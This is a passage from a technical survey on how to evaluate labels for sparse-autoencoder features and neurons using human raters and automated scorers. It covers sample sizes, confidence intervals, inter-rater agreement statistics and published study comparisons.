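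Inputs that activate a neuron weakly often look different from those that activate it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng looked at random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of their most interpretable neurons. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the wider ranges were only slightly related to them. Labels for simple properties such as colours held up better. Bricken and colleagues also found that stronger activations were more consistent with their interpretations. They had sampled the whole range because many neurons with several meanings appear to have just one if a rater sees only the top examples. The Gated SAE raters concentrated on the strongest examples, so a feature could get a "yes" from them more easily than a high score from Jermyn.

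An "unsure" option lets raters admit doubt, but researchers then have to decide how to score that answer. In the smaller CLIP-Dissect study, an average of 0.5 could mean that every label half fits, or that half of the labels fit and the rest don't, so it's better to report how many raters gave each answer. Bouchacourt and Brison's four-point scale has no midpoint, so unsure experts had to lean one way. *SAEExplainer* offers only two choices, which forces unsure raters to guess.

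Expertise matters when a label uses specialist terms. A crowd worker may not know that "urolithiasis" means kidney stones, and would then reject a passage that fits the label. Bouchacourt and Brison used only experts, so their results don't show how much worse non-experts would have done. The three annotators for *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, had high-school-level English. They wrote labels for 30 features and made 450 predictions each. If raters like these fail with a label about programming or medicine, the label may be wrong or they may not have understood it. Experience with SAEs probably also helps raters notice patterns in activating examples, so "interpretable" in the Gated SAE study means interpretable to specialists.

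## How many features, items and raters a study needs

A human rating study has three sample sizes: the number of features, the number of items that people judge for each feature, and the number of people who judge each item. With few features, a study can't say much about a labelling method in general. With few items per feature, it can't say much about any single label. If there are only one or two raters, the results may mostly reflect their habits. Published studies have made very different choices:

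| Study | Features | Items per feature | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, crowd workers | About 1,500 | Ten images, one overall rating | 3 |
| Gated SAE comparison | 342 | Several examples, one overall rating | 1 |
| SAEExplainer | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | 200 | 180 | 3 |

### How precise a percentage is

Suppose raters accept 38 of 40 labels, or 95%, and we want to know what share of all the method's labels they would accept. The usual approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 102%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100% and works better in small samples:

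$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of judgements and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 38 of 40, the interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, so a method with one bad label in seven could plausibly have produced this result. Bouchacourt and Brison's experts classified 27 of 30 passages correctly, which gives an interval from 74% to 97%. A score of 40 out of 40 would only show that the true rate is probably above 91%, whereas the simpler formula would give an interval of zero width.

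To plan a study, we can turn the simpler formula around. Estimating a share $p$ to within a margin $h$ takes about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

judgements. If the share is near one half, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 features and a margin of 5 points about 385. Shares near 0 or 1 need fewer: about 73 features for a margin of 5 points around 95%.

Comparing two labelling methods takes more features than evaluating one. If people accept 90% of one method's labels and 80% of the other's, a study needs about 200 features per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs fewer if both methods label the same features, because a feature that is hard to describe then counts against both.

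The same arithmetic applies to the number of items used to test a single label. If a rater gets 9 of 10 items right using a label, the interval for the label's true accuracy is 60% to 98%. With 90 of 100, it is 83% to 94%. Ten items can therefore be enough to identify a very bad label, but not to distinguish a good label from a mediocre one, which matters if a study sets a pass mark.

### Items from the same feature

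All these intervals assume that the judgements are independent, and items from one feature aren't. If the label is wrong, raters will probably fail on most of that feature's items, so the tenth item adds less information than the first. With $F$ features, $m$ items for each, and a correlation $\rho$ between two answers about the same feature, the answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{F\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

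independent ones. The table shows what happens to 300 answers when $\rho$ is 0.3:

| Features | Items per feature | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 188 |
| 30 | 10 | 81 |
| 10 | 30 | 31 |

If 80% of the answers are right, the margin of error is about 4.5 points in the first row and nearly 9 in the third. Adding items won't fix this, because with 30 features the equivalent number can never exceed $30/0.3 = 100$. The $n$ in the Wilson interval should be the equivalent number from this formula rather than the raw count of answers.

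A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, judging by an experiment on a related task. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could match SAE features across models. Eight participants saw the images that most activated a feature in one SAE, then chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in a second SAE. Across 2,063 choices, they were right 67% of the time for features that an automated test rated as well matched and 52% of the time for a control group of features, compared with 50% for guessing.

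Dhimoila and colleagues then fitted a model that allows features to differ in difficulty and participants to differ in skill. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.57 for features and 0.20 for participants. If an average participant has a 50% chance of being right about an average feature, that chance rises to 83% for a feature one standard deviation easier, but only to 55% for a participant one standard deviation better. By a rough conversion, two answers about the same feature have a correlation of about 0.3, while two answers by the same participant are almost unrelated.

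For a task like this one, adding features would help far more than adding participants. But eight people are too few to measure the differences between people well, and the 95% interval for the participant figure extends to 0.44. The task also had right answers, and raters' standards may differ much more when they give opinions, for example on how interpretable a feature is.

### Agreement between raters

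A study with a single rater can't estimate how much raters disagree. Having the same person rate everything again measures only that person's consistency. Someone who thinks that "won't ever stop" fits the label "*stop* after *won't*" will probably still think so next week, while a second rater may disagree.

With two raters, the obvious measure is the share of labels on which they agree. Suppose each rater passes 38 of 40 labels, but the two labels that one rater fails are different from the two that the other fails. They agree on 36 labels, or 90%, which sounds good. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

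$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater passed the same number of labels at random. Two such raters would both pass a label with probability $0.95 \times 0.95$ and both fail it with probability $0.05 \times 0.05$, so $P_e = 0.905$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.900-0.905}{1-0.905} \approx -0.05.$$

The raters agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

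Statisticians regard this as a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) examines exactly these proportions and recommends a different measure, the B-statistic, which comes to about 0.90 here. Kappa is arguably more useful for checking labels, though, because the purpose is to find bad ones, and a score of 0.90 would hide the fact that these raters never agreed that a label was bad.

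Reporting agreement separately for passes and failures shows the problem. This older proposal, which Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe, divides twice the number of shared verdicts of each kind by the total number of verdicts of that kind from both raters. That gives $72/76 = 0.95$ for passes and $0/4 = 0$ for failures. Four failure verdicts are too few to show much, and a study meant to test whether raters can spot bad labels should include more bad labels, for instance by shuffling some labels between features. Kappa also tends to be higher when raters use all categories about equally often, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, with passes and failures about equally common, agreement of only 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

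For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from lasting differences between the things rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{label}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{label}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The three variances describe how much labels differ in quality, how much raters differ in strictness, and the remaining variation. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. A second version leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ and measures consistency. If one rater gives four labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 but the absolute ICC is 0.77.

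Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the consistency ICC and the absolute ICC, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute one shows that some raters are systematically stricter. Differences in strictness do little harm if every rater scores labels from both methods being compared, as in the Gated SAE study. They matter a great deal if the study accepts every label rated 4 or higher, because the number accepted then depends on who did the rating. Expertise can affect how strict raters are. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study in which people rated an interpretability system on a five-point scale, beginners gave higher ratings than experts on all seven qualities.

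### What averaging several raters gains

The ICC above describes a single rating, but most studies average several. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

For $R_1 = 0.5$ and three raters, this gives $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

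| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The first few extra raters improve reliability most. To reach a combined reliability of 0.9, a study needs nine raters if each has a reliability of 0.5, and 21 if each has 0.3. When a study needs that many, clearer instructions may be cheaper than more raters.

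The formula has matched real ratings well. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, applied it to 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity in meaning. One rater's reliability was 0.59, and that of the average of all 13 was 0.95, as the formula predicts. They also collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair and compared the averages from the two rounds. The formula's estimates from only two ratings per pair stayed close to the measured reliability for up to 13 raters. A study can therefore estimate how much adding raters would improve reliability if it has two ratings per item, but not if it has only one.

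Wong and Paritosh advise reporting both figures. The single-rater figure measures how well people agree on the task, and the figure for the average measures the reliability of the averaged ratings that the study uses. Neither detects errors that the raters share, so agreement can be high even if every crowd worker wrongly thinks "urolithiasis" has something to do with urban planning.

Unreliable ratings also limit how well anything can correlate with them. Suppose each label has a true quality $T$, and the average rating is $T$ plus random error. For any automated score $S$ whose errors are unrelated to the raters',

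$$\text{corr}(S,\ \text{average rating}) = \text{corr}(S,\,T)\,\sqrt{R_k}.$$

Even a score that matched $T$ perfectly could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{R_k}$ with the human ratings, a limit sometimes called the noise ceiling. The ceiling is 0.71 with a single rater of reliability 0.5, and 0.87 with three such raters. An automated score that correlates at 0.6 with the single rater's judgements might therefore correlate at about 0.85 with the true quality.

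Comparing a machine with a second human can mislead for the same reason. Two raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 correlate with each other at 0.5, because both make errors. A perfect automated score would correlate with either of them at 0.71. So an automated score can match one rater more closely than a second rater does and still be no better than the average of a few raters.

### Rare concepts and careless raters

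Rater error does the most damage when few inputs fit the label. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs, and raters give the wrong answer 13% of the time whether it is present or not. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and a rater correctly marks 87 of them. The rater also wrongly marks 13% of the other 9,900, which is 1,287. Only 87 of the 1,374 "present" ratings are right, or 6%. In general, with a concept in a share $p$ of inputs and an error rate $\eta$, the share of "present" ratings that are right is

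$$\frac{p(1-\eta)}{p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\,\eta}.$$

A majority vote reduces rater error but still leaves most "present" verdicts wrong. If three raters err independently, each with probability $\eta$, the majority is wrong with probability $3\eta^2(1-\eta)+\eta^3$, which is 4.6% for $\eta = 0.13$. With that error rate, the formula gives 17% as the share of "present" verdicts that are correct.

These errors lower a label's measured correlation even if the label is perfect. With one rater and an error rate of 13%, a label that exactly matches an on-or-off feature would score 0.74 if the concept appeared in half of the inputs, but only 0.21 if it appeared in 1%. A researcher who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the label for the rare feature was much worse.

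Real errors probably aren't spread so evenly. Most presumably involve borderline cases, since few people would mark a photograph of an aeroplane as containing a dog. The calculation is therefore pessimistic for clear-cut concepts, but not for vague labels, which have many borderline cases.

### A crowd study that deals with both problems

*Beyond Top Activations* combines a way of choosing inputs with a way of pooling unreliable ratings, so that crowd workers can estimate a label's correlation over a whole dataset, in this case the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. At $0.004 per rating, it would cost $600 to have three people judge every image for one label.

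**Importance sampling** reduces the number of images. The correlation formula averages the product $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ of each image's standardised activation and concept entry. Most images contribute very little to this average, so it is wasteful to sample them as often as the rest. The best choice is to sample each image in proportion to the size of its product. The concept entries aren't known before anyone has rated the images, so the researchers used SigLIP, the image-and-text model from the section on simulation, to estimate them:

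$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i)$$

Here $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is proportional to the estimated size of the product, and $p$ is the uniform probability. Each rated image has weight $p/q$, so an image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. Strong activations are therefore common among the rated images but don't dominate the score as they do in a top-and-random set. The uniform part of $q$ keeps every weight at or below 5, so one surprising image can't dominate the result.

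Importance sampling helps more when SigLIP recognises the concept well. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, it cut the average error from 68% to 9% of the true correlation for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was still 27%. Adapting the method to text would require a model that takes little compute to run and already recognises most of the concepts. The method would probably help least with rare technical concepts.

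**Bayesian pooling** replaces the majority vote. It asks how probable it is that the concept is present, given the ratings $R$, the raters' error rate $\eta$ and a starting estimate $\pi$ of how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. If $y$ of $k$ raters answered "present",

$$P(\text{present}\mid R) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{\,k-y}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{\,k-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{\,y}(1-\eta)^{k-y}}.$$

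The starting estimate can be a fixed 5% for every image, or it can come from SigLIP. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the formula gives the following probabilities:

| "Present" ratings | Starting estimate 5% | Starting estimate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Under a majority vote, two "present" ratings out of three are enough to count a concept as present. When the concept is usually absent, those two ratings are weak evidence under the formula, which is consistent with the rare-concept calculation.

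The researchers tested both techniques on Amazon Mechanical Turk with ten neurons from ResNet-50, for which ImageNet's own annotations supplied the right answers. Nine workers judged each of 600 images per neuron. The published error rate and study design changed considerably between the first version of the paper and the version for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference:

| | First version (2025) | CVPR 2026 version |
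|---|---|---|
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Images per neuron | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per label | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Cost of the main study (1,000 labels) | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the two techniques | $108,000 | About $90,000 |

The newer figures are better for planning. With a 23% error rate per rater, a majority of three raters is wrong 13% of the time, so it takes three of them to match one of the raters assumed in the first version. According to the CVPR version, importance sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian pooling reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3, for a combined reduction of about 40 times. The expected error in a single label's correlation was still about 20% of its value with SigLIP's starting estimates and 25% with the fixed starting estimate, so the design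 is better for comparing methods over many neurons than for judging one label.

Agreement among the workers was low. Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.40 in the validation study and 0.27 and 0.19 for the two models in the main study. When three of the researchers rated a sample of the validation images, their kappa was 0.77. The workers weren't obviously careless, since they all had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Some of the disagreement came from the labels, one of which was "Undetermined Selectivity".

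The main study compared labels from five methods for 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, limited here to one concept per label. DnD and MAIA use large language models, and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are simpler. The table gives average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | ViT-B-16, fixed 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
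|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first every time. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations, whereas DnD and MAIA focus on the strongest ones and often produce labels that are too specific.

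The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. With the fixed starting estimate, where people's ratings alone decide the concept entries, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was small and not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43). It became large and significant only when SigLIP supplied the starting estimates. Errors shared with SigLIP may have favoured Linear Explanations, as they may have in Oikarinen and Weng's own tests, or SigLIP may have removed noise that was hiding a real difference. These data can't show which. The order of the bottom three methods also depends on the starting estimate, so the study doesn't settle it.

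The best design depended on the number of ratings per neuron. With fewer than about 100, SigLIP alone was more accurate than a human study. Between 100 and 1,000, combining ratings with SigLIP worked best, and above 1,000, ratings alone did. When there were fewer ratings, it was also better to use fewer raters per image. These thresholds come from ten neurons and concepts that SigLIP recognises well, so they could be quite different for SAE features in a language model.

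### Dividing a budget between features and raters

For a study that reports one average, such as a method's accuracy, a single formula shows what each sample size contributes. If the same $k$ raters judge $m$ items for each of $F$ features, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{feature}}}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{F\,m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{F\,m\,k}.$$

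Only more features reduce the first term, and only more raters reduce the third. Suppose accuracy is around 80% and the four variances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.002 and 0.06. Features then differ in accuracy by about 22 points and raters by about 4.5. A budget of 900 judgements could go as follows:

| Features | Items per feature | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 5.1 points |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 5.0 points |
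| 300 | 3 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 90 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 points |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 points |

With 30 features, the numbers of items and raters hardly affect the error. With 300 features, using one rater instead of three removes most of the gain from the extra features, even though the raters in this example are fairly similar. A study with one rater would also underestimate its error, because the third term can't be estimated from one rater's data.

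Research on rating studies outside interpretability has found that ignoring this term is a common and serious mistake. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. The paper simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using 5,000 ratings. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had given which rating, and 0.045 when it kept track of the raters. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

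The evidence is mixed on whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. Pandita and colleagues summarise two earlier studies from 2026, which mostly favoured more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the answer depends on the measure.

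Much of this conflict seems to come from the studies' different goals. In Pandita and colleagues' results for the batched comments, one rating per item was enough for measuring accuracy against the most common answer, but measures that compare the whole spread of opinions did best with 10 to 40 ratings per item. A prediction study should usually spend its money on more features, because whether a passage activates a feature has one right answer. A larger group of raters is worth paying for when they judge how interpretable a feature seems, since that is a matter of opinion.

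Each rater can judge a different set of features. With 20 raters, differences in strictness largely average out without any extra ratings. The study then needs a second rating on only some of the items to estimate the reliability of a single rater. That estimate can be used in the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how much a third or fourth rating would improve reliability.

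## How well automated scores agree with people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for a whole SAE, so researchers usually score labels automatically and ask people to check a small sample. The usual reason for the check, given by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, is that human judgement is the gold standard, and a model's judgements are acceptable only if they correlate strongly with it. This makes sense for deciding whether a feature is interpretable, but less so for deciding whether a label is correct, which depends on the feature's activations and not on what people think.

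### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word *stop*". Two people and a scorer each use the label to predict whether the feature is active in ten passages, five containing "don't stop" and five containing "bus stop". All three apply the label correctly, so they answer "active" every time. They agree with each other on every passage, but only half of their answers match the feature's activations.

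Agreement between a scorer and people shows that the model applies labels much as they do, while agreement among people shows that the question is clear enough to have a shared answer. Testing the label itself requires comparing it with the feature's real activations, which neither kind of agreement does. Checking the scorer against people is still useful, because if it applies labels as they do, a low score is less likely to mean that it misapplied the label.

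### People's ratings of labels

OpenAI's 2023 project used contractors to write labels and evaluate them. One worry was that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way no human reader could follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the labels with higher simulation scores, which is some evidence against this, although people can prefer the better of two labels when both are wrong. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 and were also better at predicting activations, so some labels must have scored lower with GPT-4 than they would have with a person as the simulator.

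Paulo and colleagues compared human ratings with five automated tests. People rated how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Each label's rating is an average over at least five passages. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and these averages, and approximate confidence intervals calculated from the sample size.

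| Test | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

Fuzzing's lead over simulation could be due to chance. If the two tests were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 12% of the time, even after accounting for both tests scoring the same labels. The gap between the top three tests and the bottom two is much harder to explain by chance.

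The order of the scoring methods also depends on the raters' task. The top grade is for labels that describe which tokens are active, and fuzzing tests nearly the same thing. Embedding scores mostly reflect a passage's topic, so they were less likely to match the raters' grades.

Since the top grade refers to an activation, the raters presumably saw only activating passages. If so, the label "the word *stop*" would have earned full marks, and the human ratings, like the rubric of Templeton and colleagues, wouldn't penalise labels that are too broad. A better automated test, which did penalise them, would then agree less well with the human ratings, so the correlation of 0.69 doesn't measure how accurate fuzzing is. Unreliable human ratings would also limit how high all five correlations could be (the noise ceiling).

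### The same task for people and models

Paulo and Belrose got closer agreement by giving people and models the same task, which needs no label. Each question shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth is an "intruder" that doesn't activate it. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator has to pick the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

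Paulo and Belrose did the human evaluation themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% across 56 SAE features from a small language model, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The rank correlation between their accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.85, with an interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91.

Other models did less well. The Pearson correlations with human accuracy were:

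| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The last row shows a method that takes much less compute, using a model with only 22 million parameters. It checks whether the vectors for passages that activate a feature are more similar to one another than to the vectors for other passages.

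Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, but its scores correlated at 0.64 with a person's because correlation ignores whether one set of scores is higher overall. People in this study mostly gave features higher interpretability scores than the models did, so a cutoff suited to human scores would reject too many features if applied to a model's scores. Similarly, the model that predicted activations in Bouchacourt and Brison's medical study gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of its answers, although roughly half of the texts activated the feature.

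On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human evaluators correlated at 0.87. Claude correlated with one of them at 0.86 and with the other at 0.69, so a study with only one of these evaluators could have reported either figure. Both evaluators were specialists who had designed the test, and each answered only three to five questions per feature.

The task contains no label, so these results can't validate one, but they can help explain a low label score. If people easily find the intruder for a feature whose label scores badly, the feature probably has a pattern that the label doesn't describe.

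### How 97.3% and 0.74 can both be true

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators repeat the whole labelling and scoring process for 30 features. The annotators studied the same activating examples as the explainer, wrote their own labels, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each feature. Jin and colleagues compared each annotator's 450 predictions with those of GPT-5-mini, their scorer.

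| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation between feature scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The first row counts individual answers. The second compares the 30 scores that a person's answers produce with the 30 from the model, where a score is the share of a feature's 15 passages predicted correctly. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 answers. If each falls on a different feature, and they go equally often in each direction, 12 of the 30 features have scores that differ by one answer. Measured in answers, the variance of the difference $D$ between the two scores is then $12/30 = 0.4$. If both sets of scores have variance $V$, their correlation is

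$$r = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{2V} = 1-\frac{0.2}{V}.$$

The same 12 disagreements lower $r$ more when scores vary less between features. If the scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of two answers out of 15, $r$ is 0.95. If nearly every feature scores 13, 14 or 15, the standard deviation might be 0.9, and $r$ falls to 0.75. A narrow spread is plausible, since GPT-5-mini's average score for SAEs of these types was about 0.92, or nearly 14 out of 15. The correlation is also imprecise. With 30 features, a value of 0.74 has a confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.87.

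The high match rate may partly reflect shared mistakes. If GPT-5-mini was right 92% of the time on these 30 features as well, about 36 of its 450 answers were wrong. A typical annotator disagreed with it on only 12 answers. Each answer is a yes or a no, so the annotator must have given the same wrong answer on at least 24 of those 36 passages.

The shared examples may explain many of these errors. If all the examples for the "stop" feature contained "don't stop", a person and a model would both write "*stop* after *don't*". They would agree perfectly, but both would wrongly reject "won't stop". To detect this kind of error, the annotators would need examples that the explainer did not see, preferably including weaker activations.

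Jin and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini as a suitable proxy for human evaluators. Their result supports this claim for average scores on this task. The result doesn't show that people can use GPT-5-mini's labels, because the annotators made their predictions from labels they had written themselves.

### Agreement about what is plausible

The human study in *From Input to Output* tests a different kind of description, which links what activates a feature to what the feature makes the model write. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A model judge scores each link from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports it. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated how plausible the links were for 40 features, without knowing the judge's scores or each other's ratings.

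The two researchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 with each other, and of 0.809 and 0.777 with the judge's scores. When ratings of 4 or more counted as a pass, the researchers agreed on 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.826). The judge agreed with one of them on 38 features and with the other on 37, so it matched each person about as often as they matched each other, though 37 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 80% to 97%. The researchers agreed less on whether the input and output meanings were equivalent, different but connected, or unconnected, giving the same answer for 70% of the features (kappa 0.576).

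The choice of features probably raised the agreement, because the sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which makes it easier for two raters to agree on the order. When a second model judge rescored the final descriptions from a larger set of 250 features, its rank correlation with the first judge was only 0.649, and the two agreed on 80.4% of the passes and failures. About 64% of the features in that set had a score of exactly 4, so a judge that was one point stricter would have failed them all. The second judge may be less reliable than a person, but the difference in samples could also explain much of the gap.

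An explanation can be plausible without matching the feature's activations. Two people and a model can all find a story about cats and cuteness convincing even if the feature is inactive on most text about cats. The system's activation test checks the match with activations separately.

### Agreement with real activations

Bouchacourt and Brison's study is the only one here that compares people's predictions directly with activations. The average ratings of five medical experts had a correlation of 0.81 with the activations, and a single expert would probably have done worse. Because there were only 30 passages, the interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.64 to 0.91. A randomly chosen activating passage got a higher average rating than a non-activating one 92% of the time, counting ties as half.

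Two choices made the task easier. The study was based on an automated task that counted a passage as activating only if the feature was among the 20 strongest of the 64 active on it, and as non-activating only if the feature was completely inactive. This left out passages on which the feature was weakly active, which are the hardest to judge. The features also had some of the highest automated scores. The result suggests that people can use labels that a model scores highly. But because the study included no low-scoring labels, it can't show that the automated score separates good labels from bad ones.

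### People's labels on an automated score

Choi and colleagues used an automated score to grade labels written by people. Four people wrote labels for several neurons, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest, who was one of the researchers, then labeled 100 neurons in six hours. That person made an average of three attempts per neuron, while the machine had 25. The machine-written labels averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the human ones, and scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. With the simulator that had no special training, they scored higher on 65. The difference in average score was statistically significant with both simulators, although much less clearly with the second (p = 0.02).

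The comparison shows that an automated explainer can write labels that score at least as well with the simulator as those of a person trying to raise the same score. Nobody judged whether the machine's labels were easier to understand or more accurate for a human reader. Choosing the annotator by simulation score should have helped the human side, while the machine benefited from extra attempts. Choi and colleagues suggest bringing the simulator closer to people by collecting the activations that people would predict from each label and training the simulator on those.

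### Comparing methods and accepting single labels

There is a fairly good case for using automated scores to compare labelling methods or SAEs. Averaging over hundreds of features cancels much of the error in individual scores, and the studies above suggest that good scorers rank features roughly as people do. Rankings of methods and SAEs can also be stable. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 ranked five types of SAE identically, and in the crowd study of image models, the same method came first whether or not a model helped to interpret the ratings.

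However, averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one method. If a simulator has learned from one explainer's wording, that explainer may score slightly too high on every feature, and adding features makes the false advantage look more certain. A human check should therefore include labels from every method in the comparison. Small differences in scores also may not be meaningful even when judges agree. The top four SAE types in Jin and colleagues' ranking were about 0.01 apart. When the team trained four types of SAE five times each with different random seeds, the average scores were within 0.002 of one another.

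The evidence is much weaker for deciding whether to accept a single label. Fuzzing scores have a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, about one in eight of the labels in the top quarter by fuzzing score would have below-average human ratings. Even with a correlation of 0.85, about one in 25 would. Someone choosing a few features to build a detector could easily pick one with such a label, because the correlation doesn't show which labels they are.

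Even those figures depend on the human ratings being right. People and models can both accept a wrong label if neither sees text that exposes the error. Finding such errors requires testing the label directly against the feature's activations, on text that includes weak activations and passages that nearly fit the label.

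## Tests with known answers, random networks and interventions

When a label for a real feature scores badly, researchers have no correct label to compare it with. They can instead build a unit that responds to a concept they choose, so they know the correct label and can check both the explainer and the scoring method against it.

### Units built to order

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 such units. Most are numeric formulas or operations on strings, such as reversing a word. The ones most like a language model's features are 140 functions that each respond to one hidden concept, such as road transport, and 60 that respond to either of two. These functions run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model with instructions to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. The output is

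$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had listed for a concept averaged 0.85, while words listed for other concepts averaged 0.08, so the functions mostly respond as intended.

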